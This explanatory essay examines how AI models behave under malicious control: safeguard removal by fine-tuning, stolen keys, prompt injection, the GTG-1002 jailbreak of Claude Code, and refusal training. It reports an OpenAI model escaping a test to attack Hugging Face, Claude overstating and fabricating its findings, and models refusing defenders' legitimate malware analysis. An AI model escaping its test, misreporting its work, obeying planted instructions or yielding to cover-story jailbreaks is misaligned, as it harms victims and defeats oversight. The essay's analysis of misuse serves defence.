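# How a released AI model's behaviour changes under a malicious actor's control

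## Default behaviour, capability and safeguards

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models train them to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and most people who use a released model see this behaviour. Whether the model would still behave this way for a malicious actor depends on how much the actor controls: the text the model receives, the service around it, or its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

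### How a model is made

The models discussed here are general-purpose models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly operate computers. Each is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

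*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the making of a model as a series of stages. The most expensive is usually pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, chemistry, programming and much else, including hazardous material unless the developer removed it beforehand. It tends to continue a text in the style of its training data, and has no consistent tendency to help people or refuse their requests.

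Those habits come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Demonstrations show the model what a good answer looks like. People also rate its answers, and the training rewards the kinds they rate highly. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests it recognises as harmful. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens fine-tuning to teaching a student through practice and feedback, and describes it as a way to get the model to use knowledge it already has.

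In rough terms, a model acquires knowledge early in training and learns how to behave later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards. The division isn't clean, though. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. For instance, developers now reward models for correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems, which adds skill as well as shaping behaviour. Still, teaching a model to refuse a question is different from removing its ability to answer.

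### What good default behaviour is evidence of

Default behaviour is what a model does for ordinary users, as its developer shipped it. Capability is what the model can do when no safeguards, either in the model or around it, restrict it. If a user asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen and the model declines, the refusal is evidence that the model tends to decline requests worded like that one, but not of whether it could have given an expert's answer or only nonsense.

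Even the evidence about a model's disposition is limited. Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish between test settings and real use more often than before, so the behaviour a tester records may differ from the behaviour a user gets.

Refusals can also keep people with good reasons from using a model's capabilities. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese model with public weights. Analysing attack code is a dual-use task because defenders need it as much as attackers do, and requests from either can look much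 the same.

A model's capabilities depend on more than its weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent acting on its own. With access to files and the ability to run code, the same model can do much more than answer dangerous questions.

### The safety gap

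*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, sets out to measure how much a model's default behaviour and capability can differ. It defines the safety gap as the difference between the harmful help a model gives as released and the harmful help it can give once someone has removed its safeguards.

The direct way to measure it would be to put realistic dangerous requests to the model and have experts mark the answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measured two things separately. For knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but stand in for hazardous knowledge. The team recorded which answer letter the model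 rated most probable, so that a habit of refusing could not conceal what it knew. For willingness they put openly harmful requests to the model, 283 of them about biological weapons, and an automated grader judged whether it complied. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product after the removal of safeguards minus the product before it.

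The main subject was Llama 3, a family of models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The table gives the biology results from tests that used a short round of fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the team's published rates.

| Size of Llama 3 model | Accuracy, as shipped | Compliance, as shipped | Compliance, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
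|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

As released, the smallest and largest models had compliance rates of 2% and 3%, so testing only for compliance in these versions would make the two models look almost the same. With Meta's safeguards removed, effective dangerous capability rose with each increase in model size, from 0.33 to 0.68. Removing the safeguards changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, which shows that they had suppressed the models' answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

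Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between shipped and stripped models widens with scale, though their figures are slightly irregular. The gap dips at 70 billion weights because Meta's shipped model of that size was laxer, even though its stripped version was stronger than those of the smaller models. The smallest model in Qwen-2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, already complied with 74% of the biology requests as shipped, and fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered the rate. A small gap is therefore not evidence of safety on its own, since it can mean that a model has little knowledge or that it barely refused requests to begin with.

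The measure is a rough proxy, as the team acknowledge. Choosing the right answer in a quiz doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through a weapons project, and if models do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins, the product overstates the danger. Fine-tuning away the safeguards also lowered scores on ordinary trivia, by 22 points for the 1-billion-parameter model but only 5 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The tests covered two families of older models with fairly ordinary safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how dangerous current models are. They do support the narrower claim that testing a model with its safeguards on can badly understate what it could do without them.

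Developers have not always tested how their models behave under a malicious actor's control. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so for their open models. The next month, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds.

### Hosted models, open weights and the layers of protection

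What a developer can do about the gap depends largely on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. People often call these models "open source", although the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models without releasing the weights.

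Open release has large benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, small organisations can adapt it to a minority language or a medical task, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open-weight models are also no longer marginal. Bengio and colleagues put the best ones less than a year behind the best closed models. A Mozilla report that Hall cites found that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

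A safeguard is anything the developer or provider uses, inside the model or around it, to stop harmful use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and any of these parts can include safeguards. Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The table lists the main layers, roughly in order of how much control each requires over the place where the model runs.

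| Layer | What it acts on | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data: the developer takes out hazardous material before the model can learn from it. | Its effect travels with the weights. |
| Refusal training | The model's behaviour: the model learns to decline requests it recognises as harmful. | It travels with the weights, but whoever holds them can undo it. |
| System instructions | The text in front of the model: the provider places standing directions ahead of the user's words. | They stay with the provider; anyone running a copy writes their own. |
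| Classifiers | Requests and answers: a separate model screens them and can block them. | They stay with the provider; a developer can publish one too, but users can switch it off. |
| Account monitoring | A user's activity over time: the provider looks for signs of misuse and can close the account. | It stays with the provider. |
| Identity checks | Access itself: the provider verifies who a customer is before granting some or all abilities. | They stay with the provider. |

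Open release leaves two of the six safeguard layers in place, and one of them is refusal training, which FAR.AI removed from Llama.

The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw a version after releasing it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A sharing platform can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but copies already on other people's machines remain.

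A hosted model keeps its safety advantages over an open model only while its weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, as users of open models can, and would have a model that is on average more capable than an open one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

Safeguards of this kind mostly address misuse, in which a person directs a model towards harm. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, opens with an example of such misuse, revealed a month earlier, in which people had used Anthropic's model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

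A misaligned model pursues harm that its user did not ask for. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to misalignment. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test that involved some sort of hacking, but the model left the test and attacked a real company.

Accidents can happen even when neither the person nor the model intends harm. A model may give a doctor false information, or a developer may unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Dombrowski and colleagues deliberately reproduced the second case by fine-tuning the largest Llama model on 50 examples containing only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. The model's compliance with the biological weapons requests rose from 3% to 60%. A business adapting a model for its customers could do the same without noticing. If it then published the adapted model, it would make misuse easier for others.

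The three can overlap like this, but their remedies differ. Fixing misalignment would not prevent misuse, and in one respect it could make things worse, since a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, calls a model without its safeguards "helpful-only".

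## What it means to control a model

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer and the software running it draws one. In symbols, the model is a probability distribution over answers:

p(y | x, s; w)

Here y is the answer, x is the user's text, s is the system instructions, and w is the model's weights. The system instructions come from the operator, a business that builds a product on the model. Both x and s can change with every request, but w stays the same until somebody trains or edits the model.

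Someone using a chat app chooses x. A business that reaches a hosted model through its programming interface also writes s. Whoever holds the weights chooses all three. (A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model changes w without holding it.)

Suppose H is the set of answers that would help with some particular harm. A malicious user looks for the x that makes an answer in H most likely, a malicious business customer can search over x and s together, and a holder of the weights can search over everything. Each wider search includes all the options of the narrower one, so

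max over x of p(H | x, s₀; w₀) ≤ max over x, s of p(H | x, s; w₀) ≤ max over x, s, w of p(H | x, s; w)

where s₀ and w₀ are the instructions and weights as the operator and developer set them. The last search only makes sense if it covers weights that the person can afford to reach from w₀, since otherwise it would include any model of that size that anyone could train from scratch.

More control over a model never reduces the harm an actor can do with it, but the inequality does not determine how much each increase in control adds. Holding the weights adds little if a cleverly written input x already gets nearly everything out of the model, but it could add a great deal if refusal training withstands almost every x.

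The formula also leaves out the provider's classifiers and any harness. A harness can act on the model's answer and include the result in the next input x.

### A changed input or a changed model

"The model behaves differently for a malicious actor" can mean that the actor has given the same model a different input, sending x′ instead of x while the weights w stay the same. It can also mean that the actor has a different model because someone has replaced w with w′. In that case, even the answers to the original input x are drawn from a different distribution, p(y | x, s; w′).

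One way to tell whether an attacker changed the input or the model is to send the original, ordinary questions again. A jailbreak in one conversation doesn't affect anyone else's. An agent's saved notes can carry the attacker's text from one session into the next, but deleting the notes ends the effect. A changed model can answer any question differently, including ones the person who altered it never thought about. The test isn't conclusive, because someone could alter a model to misbehave only on rare inputs.

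The distinction affects how far a developer's own safety tests apply. The tests are incomplete even if an attacker changes only the input, since nobody can try every x. If the attacker changes the model itself, the developer's tests were run on a different model from the one the attacker is using.

Some official definitions cover both what a model can already do and what it could do after modification. The 2023 American executive order on AI, since revoked, counted a model as "dual-use" if it performed at a high level on dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, reproduce the definition and say that developers may struggle to tell which models it covers. They also recommend that developers take extra steps to manage the risk from "downstream" developers, who build on models made by others.

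The table sets out what each degree of control allows, and what remains for the provider to do.

| Who | Can change | Result | What the provider can see | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | x | Changed input | Requests and answers | It can block answers, close the account or withdraw the model. |
| Business customer of a hosted model | x and s | Changed input | Everything sent through the customer's account, though often not who the customer's own users are | It can do the same, at the cost of cutting off the customer's honest users. |
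| Holder of the weights | x, s and w | Changed input, changed model or both | Nothing directly | Nothing on that copy |

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, note that a company hosting a model can monitor some customers more closely than others, for instance unverified ones, or everyone around an election. Users lose some privacy under closer monitoring. For models with downloadable weights, investigators have to rely instead on public traces, criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews.

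### Stolen weights, hijacked accounts and planted instructions

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights controls x, s and w, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does. The original keeps running unchanged on the provider's servers, so ordinary users would not notice the theft, and the provider might not either. The thief still needs enough hardware to run the model.

People also use the word "stealing" for distillation, which gives much less control. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* recounts that two senior American officials, Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, did so in July 2026. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. The new model has its own weights, v, chosen so that p(y | x; v) resembles the original on the questions asked. The developer has complete control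 over v but none over the original weights, w. The provider handles every question, so it has at least a chance of noticing, which it would not have with a stolen copy.

A thief can hijack a customer's account by stealing its access key, a string of characters that identifies the account to the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several examples. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, accessing Claude only through stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. In another, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to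 attack other organisations.

In these cases the thief controls x and s, as the customer did, and the weights do not change. The provider, however, takes the thief's requests to be the customer's. According to Anthropic, the thief can sell the key, use computing that the victim pays for, and have the activity recorded under the victim's name. Cancelling the key ends the thief's control, but someone has to notice the theft first. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not breach its own.

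A middleman can also change which model answers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' questions to another company's model, while software the customers had installed stole their Anthropic credentials. A buyer comparing the answers with Claude's usual ones would have seen different behaviour. Because the group controlled the connection, it could substitute another model without changing Claude's weights.

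Planted instructions are harder to place. Suppose an honest user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The agent reads the page as part of its input, so x really has two parts: the user's request u and the document d. The distribution is then

p(y | u, d, s; w)

and the attacker has written only d. The user owns the account and chose the task, but if the agent follows the planted line, the attacker decides what it does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Control in this case belongs to whoever wrote the text that the agent acts on, which may be a different person at each step.

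Anthropic reports a real attack of this kind on a company that supplies AI services. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the company's automated system for evaluating models and obtained the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models. The criminal then switched to those keys for further attacks. A follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

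The provider can train the model to treat documents as information rather than instructions, and the user can limit what the agent can access. Unlike refusal training, these measures don't depend on recognising a harmful purpose in the user, who has none. An account ban would be a poor remedy here because it would punish the victim.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It published its full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful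 intrusions.

The attackers ran Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code, inside their own framework. A person named a target, and the framework broke the job into small technical tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. These mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data that came back. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In the shorter version on its website, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six such decisions in the campaign against each target.

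Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence Anthropic published, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on the human part. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. His sworn testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

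Claude also slowed the attackers down by often overstating its findings and sometimes making things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They mostly used standard open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

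Anthropic found the campaign because it could see the traffic. It runs classifiers trained to spot cyberattacks, along with pattern-matching rules common in the security industry. According to Graham, one of these systems set off a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later shared technical traces of the attack with other AI companies. Graham said nobody had broken into Anthropic or altered Claude, and he thought the company could detect the group only because the group had to use Anthropic's systems. He used this to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic favours, but the observation about visibility doesn't depend on that policy.

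The attribution rests on evidence outsiders cannot inspect. Graham cited the network the group used to disguise its connections, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake. The network evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic has not published it in a form others can judge.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported other doubts from security researchers. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models complied with attackers 90 percent of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers were not inventing anything new.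 The article also noted the low success rate and raised the possibility that the group might have done better with more people and less AI.

Tentler's question partly misreads the 80 to 90 percent figure, which is Claude's share of the work. Anthropic gives no number for how often Claude refused. It inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and would have seen little of the work the attackers did away from Claude, such as building the framework. The share also doesn't measure importance, since choosing the target takes little time but determines what follows. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the website version of its report, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The attackers had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

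Later evidence has weakened the broader doubt that models can carry out a long attack with so little help. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so with no attacker directing it. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, though this evidence comes from the same company as the original claim. It is still unclear whether AI made GTG-1002 more successful than it would otherwise have been.

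### Did Claude's behaviour change?

The attackers used the same weights as every other customer, so the model had not been changed, but their inputs were unusual. They said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. A lie of this kind may be a jailbreak, which gets a model to give help it should refuse based on the information it has. Or it may be plain deception, in which the model's answer is reasonable for the request as stated and the only fault is that the statement is false.

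There is a good case for calling it deception. Companies do hire people to attack their systems, and those people ask for scans, exploit code and password checks. Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate in isolation. The distribution p(y | x, s; w) has no term for who is asking or why, so two people who send the same x under the same s get answers from the same distribution, whatever they intend. A model therefore can't refuse the spy without also refusing an honest tester who sends the same request, unless the input or a check outside the model includes information that distinguishes them. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem when commercial models refused them.

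The attackers made their purpose even harder to see by spreading the work over many accounts, each with its own copies of Claude. The espionage was visible in all the inputs taken together, but perhaps not in what any single copy received. Refusal training cannot make a model respond to text it never receives. The provider can compare activity across requests and accounts, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection.

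But some of the tasks fit the cover story badly. A hired tester might create a hidden account to prove that it is possible, but would have little reason to sort a client's private data by its value as intelligence, as Claude did for the attackers. Anthropic calls the incident a jailbreak and says that the attackers had to persuade Claude to take part, which suggests that Claude would have declined at least some of the work without the cover story.

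Anthropic has published no test of this, but it could replay the logged requests to the same version of Claude, once with the cover story removed and once with the real purpose stated. If Claude still helped without the story, the attackers had simply used its ordinary helpfulness. If it helped even when told the truth, its refusal training had failed. Exploited helpfulness seems to explain the scanning and mapping well, but it explains the later handling of stolen data less well, because those requests should have raised doubts by themselves.

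### From possible misuse to actual misuse

The GTG-1002 case shows that someone used a model for espionage, but not how much the model helped or how common such use is. Josh Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Girish Sastry, of OpenAI, designed their framework to separate these questions. For a given system X and malicious use Y, they divide the investigation into three stages, whose initials give the framework its name.

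| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y at all? | People or other models attack the system on purpose, a practice called red-teaming. |
| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments and comparisons with other tools |
| Observed use | Do people use X for Y in practice? | Providers' monitoring, journalism and databases of incidents |

In the notation above, a plausibility test succeeds when it finds a single x for which a harmful answer has a real chance of appearing. A failed test is less conclusive, because a better-worded request, an extra tool or a second attempt might show that the model could do the task all along. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, which would treat a harmful use as plausible if the model comes close enough that fine-tuning might make it capable.

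A single success is weak evidence of how well a model performs. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers, but the exercise did not test whether the students could have learned as much from a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry report that later studies with such a comparison had more mixed results. Performance also depends on how reliable, cheap and easy to use the model is. An attacker gains little from a model that writes useful malware once in a hundred attempts if existing software does it every time.

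Good performance doesn't show that anyone will use the model. Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is decent evidence that a model could fake public opinion, but not that anybody was using one to do so. Use also depends on motives, money and what defenders do, and analysts often guess these wrong. In the 1980s American officials worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

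Working backwards from observed use also leaves gaps. The GTG-1002 case shows that Claude can contribute to successful intrusions, but not how much it improved the group's results. A handful of about 30 attempts succeeded, and there is no comparison with the same group working without Claude. Graham's ten-person team is an estimate of the labour Claude saved, which doesn't show whether the group broke into more places.

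Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some indication of how common such misuse is. The figure counts accounts rather than attackers, and GTG-1002 alone used many. It also excludes undetected cases, which Goldstein and Sastry warn may differ systematically from detected ones. Careful attackers, for instance, are probably under-represented.

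A lack of reported misuse is hard to interpret. The misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved none of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. Mythos has safeguards that Anthropic says greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have found the other models good enough, or misused Fable or Mythos without being detected.

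A released model may not be a single system. Goldstein and Sastry point out that malicious actors may have a version without guardrails, and recommend testing the performance of different variants. Each altered set of weights is in effect a new model, and plausibility or performance results for the released model don't carry over to it. Evidence of observed use is also hardest to collect for these variants, because they run on machines that no provider monitors. A short list of known misuses of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

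## What refusal training can and cannot prevent

Refusal training is the main safeguard inside the model against a user who controls only the text x. Before release, the developer adjusts the weights to make answers in the harmful set H very unlikely. The adjusted weights then have to keep those answers unlikely for every x that anyone sends.

### How developers train refusals

The simplest method is imitation. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, such as a request for help in stalking a former partner, and pairs each with a good reply written by a person or another model. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make these replies more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of

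−log p(y* | x, s; w)

where y* is the demonstrated reply. The examples also need to include harmless requests that look alarming, paired with helpful replies. Otherwise the model may learn that the word "kill" calls for a refusal, and decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

Imitation gives the model one good reply per request but no information about which of its own replies are bad. Developers therefore add a stage of feedback. The model writes several replies to the same request, and a person or another model judges them against written rules. The developer can use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts the score r(x, y) that a reply would get. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, then shifts the weights to maximise the average of

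r(x, y) − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The second term stops the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly it does so.

Anthropic began using a model as the judge in 2022, which worked from a list of principles Anthropic called a constitution. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate practice conversations and rank possible replies.

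If only the judge has the rules, the model being trained has to infer them from its scores. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the rules directly to reasoning models, the kind that write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI first gives the model a request with the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model works through the policy before replying. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results and discards the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and replies, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. It then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, with a judge that has the policy scoring the replies. OpenAI used this method for the gpt-oss models it released in August 2025.

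That month OpenAI also described a different aim for GPT-5, which it calls safe completion. Earlier refusal training had mostly taught models to sort requests into those to answer and those to decline. Safe completion scores the content of the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. An answer that seriously breaks the policy scores zero, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low. The model scores highest when it helps as much as it safely can, for example by explaining a general principle and leaving out the dangerous details.

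Researchers at the security company Netskope may have seen the effect of this training when they asked several OpenAI models for malicious code. According to TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats*, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote it immediately, and GPT-4 refused until the researchers changed how they asked. GPT-5 did not refuse, but it steered the code towards safer functions, which made the code useless for a multi-step attack.

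### A learned tendency

All these methods make a model tend to refuse when a conversation resembles those it learned to refuse in training. The conversations may share a stated purpose, a named victim or an obviously criminal task. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues could remove Llama's safeguards and find its accuracy almost unchanged. Anthropic had a similar result with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model could still do most of its normal tasks after Anthropic edited its weights to weaken its refusals.

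Because the tendency to refuse depends on signs in the text, it can fail when those signs are missing or misleading. GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's openly harmful requests but complied in 64 percent of cases when the request came with a false cover story, according to the Swedean news site Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that several simple techniques succeeded 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Claude's safeguards also include classifiers, so the comparison between the models does not isolate the effect of refusal training. The comparison between GLM-5.3's responses is more informative about refusal training, since only the wording of the request changed.

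A refusal is also a matter of chance, because the software draws each answer from a distribution. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 1 percent of attempts at some request, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which reaches 63 percent at 100 attempts. A refusal rate that looks excellent in a test with one attempt per question may therefore offer little protection from a persistent person. On a hosted model the provider might notice the hundred attempts.

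### Whom a refusal stops

Refusals work best against people who ask for harmful help directly and are not strongly committed to their goal. Someone who wants revenge on an ex-partner, or who asks for malware out of curiosity, may well give up after a refusal. It is hard to know how many do, because people who give up leave little trace beyond the refused request.

Unskilled people who persist may also be unable to tell whether the help they eventually get is any good. GPT-5's altered code would have been especially confusing for them because it only looked like what they had asked for. Netskope also found that scripts from the older models often crashed or failed to recognise the kind of machine they were running on, faults that an expert could have repaired. This second protection depends on the models' lack of skill, so it weakens as models improve.

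Refusal training mostly slows skilled attackers down. They can reword a request, do the refused part themselves or move to a more permissive model. The GTG-1002 attackers still carried out their campaign, but they had to invent a cover story and split their work into innocent-looking pieces.

If a working jailbreak becomes public, even people who could never have found it can use it. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Axios reported this in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), nine days after the model's release. Forum talk is weak evidence that the jailbreaks worked well. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks accounts for the risk of sharing by giving a higher score to techniques that are easy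 to obtain and need little skill to use.

### When attackers and defenders send the same text

Better training can help a model recognise more harmful requests, but for some tasks nothing in the text distinguishes an attacker's request from a defender's. The model must then refuse both at the same rate. For example, it could not have told GTG-1002 from an honest tester who sent the same request.

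The cost depends on who sends the text. Suppose that A attackers and D defenders send it, and the model refuses a fraction ρ of the time. It turns away ρA attackers and ρD defenders, so each attacker refused costs D/A defenders, whatever the value of ρ. No amount of training on that text can improve the ratio. If h is the harm that the model's help would add per attacker, and b the benefit it would bring per defender, refusing is worthwhile when

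A × h > D × b

Anthropic's 2026 constitution contains a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines a thousand people sending the same message and chooses the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one of the thousand means harm, while others are worth answering even if most of them mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer.

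Exploit development is a good test of the argument. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the computer's owner does not allow, such as taking over the machine. Criminals write exploits to break in, and companies pay security testers to write them to prove that a flaw is serious. Both groups can start from a public security update, because the change in the code points to the flaw it repairs. An attacker can then target people who have not yet installed the update, while a defender can check whether their own machines are at risk. Either could give a model the old program and the update and ask for a working exploit without stating a purpose.

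Anthropic lists exploit development as a "high-risk dual use" activity in its rules for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. It writes that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose authorisation. Anthropic cannot yet limit this help to people it knows to be trustworthy, so it aims to block it for everyone. In terms of the inequality, it judges that A × h is larger, even though exploit development is part of security professionals' daily work.

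The balance differs for related tasks. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for payment, is of little use to defenders, so b is small and defenders lose little if the model refuses to help with it. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but mostly to allow it to find the rest. If an attacker could get the same result elsewhere, h is close to zero, and a refusal mainly hurts defenders.

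The argument is sound for identical inputs, but it doesn't show that refusal training is useless for dual-use work. Most inputs are not identical, and even when they are, the inequality can justify refusing everyone, as Anthropic does with exploits.

### What context can add

A model usually receives more than a single request. Its input may include earlier messages, files and the results of commands it has run, and these carry some information about intent. The gain follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

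odds of an attacker after the evidence = odds before × (how often attackers show this sign ÷ how often defenders do)

Suppose one sender in a hundred is an attacker. If a conversation contains a sign that is twenty times as common among attackers as among defenders, the probability that its sender is an attacker rises to about 17 percent (odds of 20 to 99). The model could then refuse this conversation and still help most defenders, which a rule based only on the last request could not do.

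How much this helps depends on how easily attackers can hide or fake the sign. Anybody can claim to be a security tester, so the claim soon becomes about as common among attackers as among honest users, and the ratio falls towards one. Other signs are harder to hide. For example, an attacker who wants help sorting a stolen database, as GTG-1002 did, has to show the model at least some of the data.

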